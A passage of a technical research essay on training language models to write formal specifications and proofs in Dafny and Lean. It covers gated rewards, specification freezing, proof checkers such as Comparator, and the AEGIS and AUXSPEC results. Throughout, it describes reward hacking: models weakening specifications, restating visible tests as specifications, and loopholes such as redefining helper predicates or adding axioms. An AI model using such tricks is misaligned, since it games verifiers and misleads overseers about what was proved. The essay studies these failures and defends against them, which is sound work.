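Gating the quality score on proof success can even increase the pressure to weaken specifications. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, all four weak specifications verified but only one of the four strong ones did. With the gate, the reward is 0.625 for each weak rollout, 0.875 for the strong success and 0.20 for each strong failure. After GRPO's normalisation, the strong specification's tokens have an average advantage of −0.53, compared with −0.38 when the trainer added quality and proof success with λ = 1. Under the sum, a strong specification kept its quality score when its proof failed.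 With the gate, it loses that score and gets the same 0.20 as any other non-vacuous file that compiles but does not verify.

Joint credit also remains under the subset reward in Yan and colleagues' main configuration. That reward adds a reason to write strong specifications, but the verification reward still applies to the whole output, including the specification.

The last row of the ablation, the usual defence of the gate, supports a narrower claim than Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the gate is essential for producing provable specifications. The experiment removed the verification reward from both the postconditions and the invariants, so the model no longer received any reward for learning to prove things. The low verification rate may therefore reflect a lack of training in proof as much as false specifications. Yan and colleagues' variant without a verification reward has the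 same ambiguity, although its verification rate stayed above the starting model's. This may be because their references came from verified programs, which would steer the model toward provable statements.

Neither study tried decoupled credit, in which proof success doesn't affect the advantage given to specification tokens. Their ablations change what the reward contains, but every token in the output still receives the same advantage. They therefore show that the choice of rewards affects specification strength, but not how much of the weakening decoupling would remove. The closest controlled comparison, for a method called MONA, comes from models that write unit tests and then code, not from verified code.

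## What does freezing a specification before proof search prevent, and what does it leave open?

In the experiments by Yan, Huang and their colleagues, one model wrote the specification and the proof in a single output. An obvious way to separate the two is to finish and lock the specification before searching for a proof, as several systems for verified code already do. The lock stops a prover from succeeding by editing the statement, which is a risk with agents that can revise a file many times. But it does not change what a specification writer learns from proof rewards, and it cannot improve a weak specification.

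### The procedure

1. A model or a person writes the specification. The writer can see the task description and perhaps the program, but no proof attempts.
2. The verifier checks that the specification compiles. In Lean, the missing proof is marked by the placeholder `sorry`.
3. A filter removes vacuous and contradictory specifications. Known examples help here. If a specification accepts a right output for an input that it covers, its conditions are not contradictory, and if it rejects a wrong one, it is not vacuous.
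4. The trainer scores the specification using evidence other than the proof, and stores the score.
5. The system records the exact text of the specification, every definition it uses and the files it imports, in a place where the prover cannot write.
6. The prover searches for a proof. It can add lemmas and invariants of its own.
7. A separate program compares the final file with the record, checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and runs the verifier again.

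Scoring the specification before proof search prevents the search from influencing the score. The same reasoning applies to anything else that could be adjusted to suit the proof. The system in *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which verifies translated Python programs, fixes the meaning of library functions and the precondition before the specification is visible. It also tests the precondition for inconsistency and rechecks the frozen parts after every round of repair.

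The final comparison matters because a passing file may contain a different theorem from the one specified. *RAIN* (2026) describes a check for the proof assistant Rocq that records the target statement in advance and rejects any change to it, even if the modified project passes. Ma and colleagues' audit also requires an exact match, so it rejects strengthened clauses as well as weakened ones. This is stricter than necessary, since a program that meets a stronger postcondition also meets the original, but it means the checker doesn't have to prove that one statement implies the other.

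Checking the list of axioms a proof depends on closes another loophole. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a prover that can add them can assume the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms that are safe to permit. If a proof or any lemma it relies on is incomplete, the axiom `sorryAx` also appears in the list. Rocq's `Admitted` command and Dafny's `assume` statement also allow claims to be accepted without proof, so a checker for those languages has to search for them.

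### Why the lock must include helper definitions

Suppose that the specification of `Max`, restricted to non-empty arrays, uses a helper predicate:

```
ghost predicate IsMax(m: int, s: seq<nat>) {
  m in s && forall k :: 0 <= k < |s| ==> m >= s[k]
}

method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures IsMax(m, a[..])
```

If a prover replaces the body of `IsMax` with `true`, the `ensures` line is unchanged but now permits any integer. A checker that compares only the `requires` and `ensures` clauses would accept the file. In Tan's first Dafny run, the check for changed specifications compared only those clauses, ignoring whitespace. Tan does not report that a model exploited this. In later runs, the model returned separate pieces of code, which the trainer inserted into the editable regions of a fixed template. This is safer, provided the template keeps the definitions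 used by the specification outside those regions.

The same trick works in Lean, where a user can override the standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out. Custom notation can also change what a line means without changing its characters, so freezing the text alone does not guarantee that its meaning stays the same.

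Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging untrusted proofs, addresses this by comparing what the names refer to. It takes a trusted "challenge" file, which states the theorem, and a "solution" file from the prover. It builds both in a sandbox and checks that every declaration used in the theorem's statement is the same in both. It then checks the axioms and replays the solution through Lean's kernel. The prover can still add any number of lemmas, because the comparison covers only what the statement depends on.

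Building a Lean file can run arbitrary code, so an untrusted solution could tamper with the challenge. Comparator's guarantee therefore assumes that nobody has already compiled a potentially hostile file in the same environment. In Lean's *lean-eval* benchmark, the solver can edit one submission file and a folder of helpers, but not the challenge, the build file, the checker's configuration or the file that connects the submission to the challenge.

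When a specification leaves a definition open, the solver can fill it in a way that makes the proof trivial. In an example from Comparator's documentation, the challenge is to prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to `ChallengeSolution`, which the solver is supposed to define as either true or false. The solver can instead define it as the Riemann hypothesis itself. According to the documentation, solutions of this kind always need another check, possibly by a person. The incentive described in earlier sections applies here on a small scale, because the solver writes part of the statement as well as the proof.

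All of these checks assume the locked statement is correct. If a model wrote it, somebody still has to check that it expresses the intended requirement. One participant in a Lean community discussion called using AI to generate challenge files automatically "an easy trap for correctness".

### AEGIS and EasyProver

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest example of the procedure covered here. It introduces AEGIS, which produces verification tasks from programming problems, and EasyProver, which tries to solve them.

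AEGIS begins with an agent that writes solutions to LeetCode problems in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates each solution into Lean, and AEGIS keeps it only if the Rust program passes its tests and the Lean version gives matching outputs. This left 2,045 programs from 2,356 problems. A second agent then writes theorem statements about each program, using the original problem, the translated program and some example inputs and outputs. It can also use Lean to check that a statement compiles. Some statements are meant to be true and others false, such as ones with a missing precondition. AEGIS then filters out duplicates and trivial or vacuous claims. The pipeline produced 11,533 candidate statements, about 5.6 per program.

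AEGIS freezes each surviving statement before passing it to EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training. The model can split the work among many copies of itself, and the hardest proofs used more than 300. It can prove either the statement P or its negation ¬P, but it can change only the body of the proof. Comparator makes the final check, so an agent's report of success is not enough for a proof to be accepted.

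A prover that can prove ¬P as well as P can refute false statements. Without that option, it can only run out of time on them. On NTP4VC, an existing collection of 600 verification tasks, EasyProver found 588 proofs and 9 refutations. If it had only been able to prove P, those nine statements would have looked like difficult theorems.

For their main test of AEGIS, Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 statements about 1,257 programs, with a 30-minute limit for each statement. They excluded statements that AEGIS had requested to be false or that an automatic search for counterexamples had already refuted. EasyProver attempted 1,997 statements. It proved 1,054, or 52.7% of the sample, and left the other 943 unresolved, so it refuted none.

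The proof rate depended heavily on the kind of statement, at 84.1% for statements about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts. It also varied with problem difficulty, from 66.7% for easy problems to 37.6% for hard ones. The categories cover different programs and may differ in more than strength, so this is not a controlled test of whether weaker statements are easier to prove. It does show that a writer can greatly change the proof rate by choosing what kind of statement to write.

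Some of the frozen theorems are weak. One concerns a program that sorts the even positions of a list in ascending order and the odd positions in descending order. The theorem requires only that the program finish without an error and return a list of the same length as its input, so a program that returned the input unchanged would satisfy it. The accepted file is still 336 lines long, because the proof has to cover six loops and show that none of them reads or writes outside a list.

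Another theorem has the postcondition `True` but still guarantees something, because the Lean version treats arithmetic overflow, invalid indexing and endless loops as possible results, and the theorem rules them out. The same postcondition would be vacuous as a Dafny `ensures` clause on a method that always terminates. A filter that rejected every postcondition of `True` would discard this modest but legitimate guarantee. Weak statements can also be hard to prove. EasyProver ran out of time on a theorem stating only that a merge sort with eight loops finishes successfully.

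### Within an episode and across episodes

Freezing a specification prevents the prover from weakening it within an episode, meaning one attempt at one task. However, the specification writer can still learn across episodes that easier statements earn more reward. Under joint credit, the update for the specification tokens contains the proof probability p(S) even if the trainer freezes S before the prover starts, because the prover's result is still used to update the writer.

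The experiments by Yan and Huang effectively froze each specification before the model wrote the loop invariants. In a Dafny file, the `ensures` clauses come before the invariants, and a model that writes from top to bottom cannot go back to change a clause when the proof turns out to be difficult. The models still learned to write weak specifications, because training on the reward for the whole file changed the clauses they wrote in later rollouts. Explicit freezing adds the most for agents that work over many turns, which can otherwise edit the specification after seeing a proof fail.

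The AEGIS results suggest how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the writer received a reward of 1 for every statement that EasyProver proved. At the published rates, the average reward would be 0.84 for an edge-case statement and 0.31 for an explicit contract, even though the prover could not change either. Ganguly and colleagues did not train the writer or test their proposal for rewarding it.

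The incentive can also return without an explicit proof reward if a team discards the unresolved statements and fine-tunes the writer on the proved ones. If edge-case statements and explicit contracts began in equal numbers, explicit contracts would make up only 27% of the training data at the AEGIS rates. The writer would see fewer hard-to-prove statements, just as if the trainer had rewarded it for avoiding them. To prevent this, the team would have to select the writer's training data by the quality score stored before the search.

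### What a Dafny model learned from fixed specifications

Tan's thesis shows what can happen when specifications are fixed but some are poor. His first run trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 618 tasks and tested it on 265 others, all derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems.

The 2.2% and 58.1% mentioned earlier are average rewards on the held-out tasks, and the 58.1% is from the best checkpoint. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 53.9%. Because files that only compiled earned 0.1, an average of 58.1% means that between 53% and 58% of the files verified.

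Tan then read the outputs he had logged throughout training for five held-out tasks. Many of the successful programs were only a line or two long. One was for Cowbell Packing, the task mentioned earlier where returning 0 was enough. In the Farm-area task, the specification required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, a helper function in the same file that computed `a * b - a - b + 1`. The model's program called the helper and returned its result.

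Tan classes both as specification hacking, but they are different problems. The Cowbell Packing specification is weak, so a user who relied on it would get a useless program. The Farm-area specification permits exactly one result for each valid input, and the model's program returns it, so the user has a correct program if the formula is right. The problem there is in training, where the model earns the full reward without learning to write an algorithm or a proof. A measure of how many wrong outputs a specification rejects would detect only the first problem.

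This experiment shows that freezing a specification preserves any weaknesses it already has, and that training can teach the model to exploit them. It does not show a specification writer learning to choose easy statements, because it had no writer to train. Five tasks are also too few to say how much of the increase came from poor specifications.

Tan responded by improving the data. He returned to the full benchmark of 2,334 Dafny problems from which the tasks came and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 score each one from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it leaked. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS but 294 of the 443 from DafnyBench.

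| Training run | Before training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 7B model, one attempt: average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks, 7B model, one attempt: average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, 30B model, up to four attempts: share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The lower rewards on the filtered tasks fit the idea that poor specifications had inflated the first result. But the filter also removed easy tasks, the mix of sources changed, and the model had to use a new output format, so the size of the drop does not show how large the inflation was. The reward on the training tasks also fell during the later decline from 24.7% to 9.7%, so that decline was not ordinary overfitting.

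In the last run, the model could read the verifier's error messages and try again. Tan warns against crediting the improvement to this feedback alone, because he changed the model, the reward and the number of attempts at the same time. In the logged held-out attempts, 87 of the 90 successes came on the model's first try, before it saw any error messages. The larger model had mostly become better at writing correct files, and it rarely repaired a failed one.

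### When a frozen specification is wrong

Specifications contain mistakes, so a system with a lock also needs a rule for opening it. A rule that keeps the protection is:

*A refutation or a failed test may reopen a frozen specification. A failed proof search may not.*

A refutation shows that the program and the specification disagree. Most specifications make a claim about every permitted input, so a single counterexample can refute them. For example, a specification might say that `Max` returns a number strictly greater than every element. One run on `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` refutes it, because the program returns 5 and 5 is not greater than itself. A failed test shows that the specification disagrees with a known answer, either by rejecting a right output or by accepting a wrong one. A failed proof search shows neither. As the earlier calculation illustrated, it is especially weak evidence against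 a difficult specification, the kind a writer under pressure would most like to replace.

The merge sort theorem in AEGIS covers lists of 1 to 50,000 elements, and there is every reason to think it is true, but the proof search failed. If that failure were enough to reopen the theorem, the writer could lower the upper limit from 50,000 to 1. The program copies and returns a one-element list before any merging begins, so the change would remove most of what had to be proved and nearly all of the guarantee.

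The evidence for reopening the specification must also come from a source the prover does not control. Otherwise a stuck prover could invent a failed test to get an easier statement. In AEGIS, a counterexample from the automatic search counts as a refutation only after Lean checks it. For tests, the expected outputs should be fixed before proof search begins.

Even a valid refutation does not determine what to change. If the program has a bug, the specification should stay as it is. If the specification is wrong, the writer might remove more of it than the error requires. For example, replacing "greater than" with "at least" corrects the false specification of `Max`, but deleting the clause would also eliminate the refutation. The new version should therefore go through the filter and scoring again, and it should still reject the wrong outputs that the old one rejected, such as 3 for `[3,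 1, 4, 1, 5]`. The system then locks the new version and discards any proof of the old one.

Existing projects use similar rules. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline that locks each accepted component so that later repairs cannot weaken it. They reopened 31 of 3,037 problems after proof attempts exposed actual errors in the statements. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), on a compression library written in C, forbids its proving agents to change any definition or lemma statement. An agent that finds a goal unprovable must explain why and propose one fix, but it cannot apply the fix itself. A person reviews every change to a specification. A failed proof can therefore start an investigation, but the prover does not decide the outcome.

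When nobody finds a refutation, the rule keeps a statement frozen whether or not it is true. In the AEGIS sample, it would leave all 943 unresolved statements frozen, with no way to tell the true ones from the false. If each used its full 30 minutes, the searches took about 470 hours in total, and Ganguly and colleagues say such searching "gives no signal". Many of these statements are probably true, since the earlier search had already removed those with easily found counterexamples. A true statement cannot be refuted, so the only ways forward are a better prover, more time or a person who can supply the missing idea.

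False statements can also stay frozen. The automatic search for counterexamples tries concrete inputs, so it works only when a computer can evaluate the claim on each input. It may also miss an error that occurs only for very large or unusual inputs.

A team can recover some of the lost effort without relaxing the rule. It can keep the unresolved statements and retry them after the prover improves. The prover can also prove a weaker theorem under a different name, which gives the user a partial guarantee. The record should then list the original as unproved, and the weaker theorem should not earn the original's proof reward.

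## How can a specification be scored without using proof success?

Freezing a specification helps to train its writer only if the trainer can score it on something other than proof success. The score q(S) should depend only on the specification and on evidence that the trainer fixed before proof search. It should also fall in two situations: when S accepts a wrong output, and when S rejects a right one. (In practice, trainers usually treat the outputs of a trusted solution as the right ones.)

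### Testing a specification in both directions

The negative tests that Huang and colleagues use cover only the first situation. If S′ is weaker than S, then S rejects every wrong output that S′ rejects. So a score that counts rejected wrong outputs can never fall when the model strengthens a specification, even if the specification becomes false. The earlier example of `ensures false` gets full marks, but so do ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model writes this for `Max`:

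```
ensures m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The model's specification omits the exception for the empty array. An empty array has no elements, so the specification rejects every output for `[]`, including the correct one, -1. Yet it rejects all four wrong outputs from the earlier example, while the strong specification, which is true because it includes the exception, rejects only three.

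Huang and colleagues exclude false specifications by requiring the file to verify first, which makes the reward depend on the proof probability p(S) again. Positive tests can filter out many of the same specifications without a prover. A positive test pairs an input with its correct output, and the specification passes if it allows that pair. A single failure is a counterexample showing that the specification is false for the trusted solution, so the trainer can give it a score of zero. These tests would add almost no extra work for Huang and colleagues, because they already run the program to get the real outputs.

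The table uses two positive tests for `Max` (output 5 for input `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` and output -1 for input `[]`) and the four negative tests. A specification's score is the share of wrong outputs it rejects, or zero if it rejects either correct output.

| Specification of `Max` | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ensures true` | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| At least every element | 2 of 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
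| Also an element, if the array is not empty | 2 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Also an element, with no exception | 1 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| `ensures false` | 0 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Complete: all three clauses | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| The last element, or -1 if the array is empty | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The specification in the last row is wrong but gets a perfect score, because the largest element of `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` comes last. A verifier would have rejected it, and so would a third positive test, such as 5 for `[5, 1, 4]`. Tests therefore accept some false specifications. A verification gate also makes errors, and they are worse for training, because it rejects some true specifications, which tend to be the ones that are hard to prove. Which errors the tests miss depends on the inputs the trainer chose, and the trainer can always add more.

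Positive tests can also be wrong because of bugs or other faults in the solution they are based on. If a problem has several right answers, the trainer may treat a right answer as wrong because the solution doesn't return it.

### Writing the postcondition twice

Testing a specification means evaluating it on a concrete input and output, which isn't always possible. A condition that begins "for every natural number" would take forever to check case by case. Huang and colleagues leave out methods whose specifications they cannot compile into an executable form. Wang and colleagues report that earlier projects in Lean turned each test into a small theorem and tried to prove it. The score then depends on a prover, and a test stays unresolved if the prover fails.

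AUXSPEC, Wang and colleagues' Lean system, has the model write the postcondition in two forms. The declarative postcondition defines what a correct output is, using quantifiers where needed. The executable postcondition is a function that returns true or false. A theorem in the file states that the two agree on every valid input, so if the theorem holds, running the executable form also tests the declarative one.

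In one example, the task is to decide whether a list contains a run of at least two adjacent numbers whose sum is a multiple of k. The declarative form requires that there be two positions and an integer n such that the numbers between the positions sum to n · k. Lean can't try every integer n, so the executable form uses an equivalent condition: for some pair of positions within the list, k divides the sum.

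In Wang and colleagues' dataset, Lean could derive the executable form from the declarative one for 35.5% of the problems, which guarantees that the two forms agree. For the rest, the model wrote the executable form separately, and it could be wrong. They leave the theorem that the two forms agree unproved during data synthesis, training and evaluation, and prove it afterwards as an audit, so no prover affects the reward.

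### Fixed tests and locked stages

Wang and colleagues fix about nine tests for each problem before generating anything. The right outputs come from an existing reference solution. A language model proposes wrong outputs that a careless specification might allow, such as near misses, and the pipeline discards any that match the reference solution's output or merely reorder it. Other tests use invalid inputs, which the precondition must reject. A specification admits any output on an input outside its precondition, so a test that pairs a valid input with its right output will pass even if the precondition wrongly excludes that input. AUXSPEC therefore runs the precondition on its own, against both valid and invalid inputs.

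The pipeline then writes the code in three stages: first the precondition and declarative postcondition, then the executable postcondition, then the implementation. It locks each part once it passes its checks, so if a later part fails, the model may revise only that part. The instructions for repairing a specification also forbid some changes that look purely technical, such as limiting a quantifier to a range that isn't in the problem. If the only repair that compiles would weaken the meaning, the model must return the specification unchanged.

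This produced 3,037 complete problems from 3,109 LeetCode tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on these problems and others from the contest site Codeforces. They then applied reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. The models write specifications in some tasks and implementations in others, but they are never trained to write proofs, so AUXSPEC tests a specification reward without a proof reward.

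### The reward and its rules against shortcuts

For a specification, the reward is the value attached to the first check it fails:

- 0 if the output contains no usable code
- 0.1 if the file does not compile
- 0.2 if a test fails
- 0.1 if the model has altered the given tests
- 0.1 if the specification is tautological, meaning that it computes the answer with an algorithm instead of saying what a correct answer is
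- 0.4 if a language-model judge finds that it omits a condition or rejects a right answer
- 1 if it passes everything

A specification that states the right condition, but over a list of candidates that it builds itself, passes every check and gets 0.4.

The values deliberately dip after the test stage because a tautological specification passes the tests, but proving a program against it may show only that two copies of an algorithm agree, even if they share a bug. Wang and colleagues replayed their training data to test the effect of a higher value. At 0.3, tautological specifications would have had a positive advantage in groups where nothing passed every check, so training would have made them more common. At 0.1, their average advantage was negative in every group.

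A specification normally has to come with 12 tests, and a test counts only if it calls something the model defined, which excludes a test that is just `true`. A file with too few valid tests gets a reward of 0.1. The reward is zero if the specification treats the tested inputs as special cases or its precondition excludes a tested value. A file is treated as failing to compile if it adds axioms or leaves a proof unfinished anywhere except in its two theorems.

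### What reinforcement learning added

The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts succeeded. AUXSPEC-Test has 300 held-out problems from the same dataset. Verina is a separate collection of 189 hand-written Lean problems, and these figures are for prompts without test cases.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain over fine-tuning | Gain over base |
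|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, AUXSPEC-Test | 0.7 | 24.3 | 82.7 | 58.4 | 82.0 |
| 27B, AUXSPEC-Test | 14.3 | 40.7 | 84.3 | 43.6 | 70.0 |
| 9B, Verina | 7.0 | 65.6 | 90.5 | 24.9 | 83.5 |
| 27B, Verina | 21.9 | 77.2 | 90.5 | 13.3 | 68.6 |

The gains over the base models are a poor measure of the reward's effect, because they include what the models learned from fine-tuning on worked examples. Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement on Verina, while reinforcement learning accounts for most of it on AUXSPEC-Test. However, AUXSPEC-Test accepts specifications based on nearly the same tests and judgements as the reward. Verina's gains of 13 and 25 points are smaller but better evidence that specifications became more accurate, because Verina compares each specification with a human-written reference on test cases the model has not seen.

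Some of the improvement is also just better Lean. Between the first and last 40 training steps, the share of outputs that failed to compile fell from 49.0% to 15.5% for the larger model and from 66.0% to 10.7% for the smaller one. (These figures include the outputs for implementation tasks.)

### When the writer can see the tests

The training prompts include the test cases, including the wrong outputs, so a model could write a specification that covers only those cases. For example, a specification for `Max` could say that the result is 5 if the array is `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` and -1 if the array is empty. It would pass all six tests in the earlier table but allow any result for every other array.

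Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they removed the language-model judges and gave full reward for passing the tests. The 9B model began restating the test cases as its specification. By the end of the run, the training reward accepted about 85% of its specifications, but single-attempt accuracy on AUXSPEC-Test had dropped from a peak of 35.8% to 20.0%. Tautological specifications rose from 1.9% of the evaluation samples at step 50 to 58.8% at step 150. On Verina, the final model succeeded 88.4% of the time with test cases in the prompt and 52.0% without them.

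A specification reward that is decoupled from proof success can therefore still be exploited. Decoupling removes the incentive to write specifications that are easy to prove, but the model can still learn to write ones that easily score well. Hidden tests would close this loophole, though Wang and colleagues did not train a model with them.

The reverse experiment kept the judges and removed the tests. After about 4,100 training prompts, the model wrote an acceptable specification on 24.3% of single attempts, compared with 34.9% with the full reward after a similar number of prompts. The corresponding rates for implementations were 34.4% and 65.0%. The judges missed errors in the code that running it once would have exposed.

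### What the audits could detect

Wang and colleagues checked their own acceptance criteria in two ways, and the two found mostly different errors.

First, they tried to prove for all 3,037 problems that the declarative and executable postconditions agree. This exposed errors in 31 problems, about 1%, all of which had passed the tests and the judges. In 19 of them, the mistake was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never run directly. An agreement proof covers every valid input, so it catches differences that a handful of tests would miss. But if the model misread the problem and wrote the same mistake into both forms, the proof still succeeds.

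Second, one author compared each of the 300 problems in AUXSPEC-Test with its description and found errors in 21. A later attempt to prove the implementations correct exposed an error in one more. These 22 problems had 23 faulty parts: 3 preconditions, 10 postconditions and 10 implementations. The often-quoted 7% is therefore the share of problems with an error in any part, and specifications account for 13 of the 23 faulty parts.

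Nine of the specification errors were in problems that already had an agreement proof. Someone reading the problem description can catch such shared misreadings, but can also overlook a detail of Lean's grammar. In one problem, Lean grouped the symbols of a postcondition differently from how they read on the page, so no output satisfied it. The reviewer missed this error, which surfaced during the proof attempt.

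The same two checks on the trained models' work gave similar results. Agreement proofs succeeded for 99.2% of accepted specifications, while reviewers confirmed 90 of 100. All ten errors were in preconditions that permitted inputs the problem rules out, for example by omitting a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. A precondition that permits too much makes a specification too *strong*, because the program then has to be right on inputs it will never receive. Proof reward encourages the opposite error, specifications that are too weak. Wang and colleagues suggest that their criteria put little weight on preconditions, which only a few tests check. Leaving the prover out of the score also removes failed proofs as a signal, and these might have drawn attention to some of the errors.

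### References, equivalence and judges

Tests need a trusted solution. Other scores use different evidence.

**Implication against a reference.** The subset reward from Yan and colleagues, described earlier, uses a prover to check whether the new specification is at least as strong as a reference. This detects specifications weaker than the reference, but by itself it doesn't detect ones that are too strong, since `ensures false` implies anything. Checking the implication in both directions would fix that but would require a second proof.

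The reference specification must also be good. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written Dafny examples that others had treated as correct. Fourteen had a flawed specification or program, counting faults that another group had already reported. A weak reference sets a low target. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to improve on deliberately weak references, it succeeded on 54% of validation problems, but almost none of its specifications were complete.

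**Equivalence between code and specification.** Zeng and colleagues propose a score that needs no reference. Dafny must prove that the program meets its specification, and then that the specification permits nothing else. For the weak specification of `Max`, the second check would look like this (adapted from their example with two integers):

```
method CheckMax(a: array<nat>) {
  var m: int := *;
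  assume forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k];
  var r := Max(a);
  assert r == m;
}
```

The asterisk gives `m` an arbitrary value, and the next line assumes that this value satisfies the specification. Dafny then has to prove that `m` equals the program's result, `r`. It uses only the specification of `Max` here, so it has the same information about `r` and `m`. Dafny can therefore prove the assertion only if the specification allows a single output for each input. The check fails here because the specification allows 5, 14 and 100 for the same array.

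For a deterministic program, this is a strict test of completeness, but it has three weaknesses as a training reward. It penalises a specification that rightly allows several answers. It assumes the precondition, so `requires false` would pass both checks. And if the model also writes the program, it can pass by simplifying both. In an evaluation on new problems, GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at only 2.65%. Zeng and colleagues found that many of these used a simplified program that did not do what the user had asked, so they add a second step that compares the specification with the original request.

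In that second step, language models judge the specification. One model translates it back into ordinary language, and another compares the translation with the original problem. The prompt asks the first model to imagine the least code that would satisfy the specification and describe the problem that this code solves, so a vacuous specification turns into a visibly trivial problem. Judges need little besides the problem description and can flag both weak and over-strong specifications, but their verdicts are unreliable. In one AUXSPEC problem, a judge identified a real defect and then accepted it on a second reading.

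| Score | What it needs | How it fails | Calls a prover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tests alone | A trusted program | Favours over-strong and false specifications | No, unless a verification gate comes first |
| Positive and negative tests | A trusted solution and an executable specification | Misses errors on untested inputs, and the writer can copy visible tests | No |
| Implication against a reference | A trusted specification | Gives no credit for improving on the reference, and one direction alone accepts `ensures false` | **Yes** |
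| Equivalence with the code | A program | Accepts a program and specification that share a mistake | **Yes**, including for the proof itself |
| Language-model judge | The problem description | Overlooks errors and gives inconsistent verdicts | No |

### How a prover brings the incentive back

The equivalence score cannot serve as a decoupled reward because its first half requires proving that the program meets the specification. A specification gets no credit unless that proof succeeds, so the score depends on p(S).

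Checking implication against a reference specification depends less directly on proof success, since it compares two specifications and ignores the program. But the comparison can still time out. Let c(S) be the probability that the prover finishes the comparison within the time limit. If a timeout counts as zero, the expected score is q(S)c(S), and c(S) scales the credit for the specification tokens just as p(S) did under joint credit. The writer would learn to prefer specifications that are easy to compare, which may well be the simpler ones.

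The wording of a specification can affect whether a proof succeeds. Zeng and colleagues describe a method whose precondition said that every `k` in `queries` lies within a certain range. Verification failed because Dafny could not use this to show that a particular query was in range. Restating the precondition in terms of `queries[i]` for every index `i` fixed the problem. A score that depended on this proof would give the first version no credit, even though both versions mean the same thing.

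Ignoring timeouts is no better than counting them as failures. If the trainer averages only over the comparisons that the prover settles, the writer can raise its score by making unfavourable comparisons too hard to settle. If the trainer uses a judge for the unsettled comparisons, difficult specifications are scored by a different, possibly more lenient, method.

Execution has time limits too. An executable postcondition that tries every subset of a list becomes too slow as the list grows, and AUXSPEC counts a file that exceeds the limit as failing to compile. This could favour specifications that are fast to run, but small test inputs can reduce the effect. AUXSPEC rejects any test that contains a list or string of more than 128 items.

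## Can one model be trained so that proof reward does not reach the specification?

One model can learn to write both specifications and proofs if the specification score ignores the prover and the trainer controls which reward applies to which tokens. The trainer calculates the advantage for specification tokens from the specification reward and the advantage for proof tokens from the proof reward. Proof success then has no direct effect on the specification within a single update. The evidence that this works comes from models that write unit tests and models that call software tools. In their verified-code experiments, Yan, Huang and their colleagues gave every token in a file the same advantage.

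### Separate advantages for the specification and the proof

Suppose the model writes N specifications for a prompt, S₁ to S_N. The trainer scores each one with q, freezes it, and has the model attempt M proofs of it. Let V_ij be 1 if the verifier accepts proof j of specification i, and 0 otherwise. Every token of specification i then receives the advantage

A_spec(i) = (q_i − mean(q₁, …, q_N)) / std(q₁, …, q_N),

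and every token of its proof j receives

A_proof(i, j) = (V_ij − mean(V_i1, …, V_iM)) / std(V_i1, …, V_iM).

The trainer uses these values in the usual clipped GRPO objective instead of a single advantage for the whole file. Apart from the normalisation, this is the decoupled update given earlier, so the proof probability p(S) no longer affects the credit for writing S. The proof tokens are still trained to raise p(S).

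To use separate advantages, the trainer has to label each token as specification or proof. Dafny's keywords determine most of the labels, because `requires` and `ensures` lines belong to the specification and `invariant` lines to the proof. Helper predicates used in the specification, and any reasoning the model writes before the specification, should also be labeled as specification. If the model also writes the program, its tokens should be labeled as proof, because they also affect whether the file verifies.

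### Comparing proofs of the same specification

The formula for A_proof compares each proof only with other proofs of the same frozen specification. The table illustrates why, using the earlier group of eight rollouts, in which all four proofs of a weak specification succeeded but only one of four proofs of a strong one did. It shows the proof tokens' advantages under two ways of comparing the proofs.

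| Proof attempt | Compared with all eight | Compared with the same specification |
|---|---|---|
| Weak specification, succeeded (4) | +0.77 | 0 |
| Strong specification, succeeded (1) | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Strong specification, failed (3) | −1.29 | −0.58 |

When the trainer compares all eight proofs together, all four proofs of the weak specification get credit for succeeding at an easy task, although none did better than the others. Comparing proofs only within each specification removes that credit. It also more than doubles the advantage of the one successful proof of the strong specification, which is the attempt the model can learn most from.

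Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, explain that a group's average reward estimates how well the model does from the initial prompt. Once the model has written a specification, the relevant estimate is how well it does from *that* specification, which the group average doesn't provide. They call this mismatch a bias in the advantage, but it doesn't change the average direction of the update, because their own derivation shows that a baseline which depends only on earlier text cancels out on average. It does add noise, which can be large with a few rollouts per prompt.

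The comparison needs at least two proof attempts for each specification. If the model writes eight complete files with eight different specifications, each proof is the only one in its group, and the formula gives it no advantage. The trainer therefore has to stop generation at the end of each specification and sample several continuations from there.

### Three meanings of "decoupled"

Papers on training with several rewards use "decoupled" for three different operations, and only the third keeps proof reward away from the specification. A trainer can keep separate *scores*, so that q and V are different numbers. It can use separate *normalisation*, rescaling each score within the group before adding them. Or it can assign separate *credit*, so that each score affects only its own tokens.

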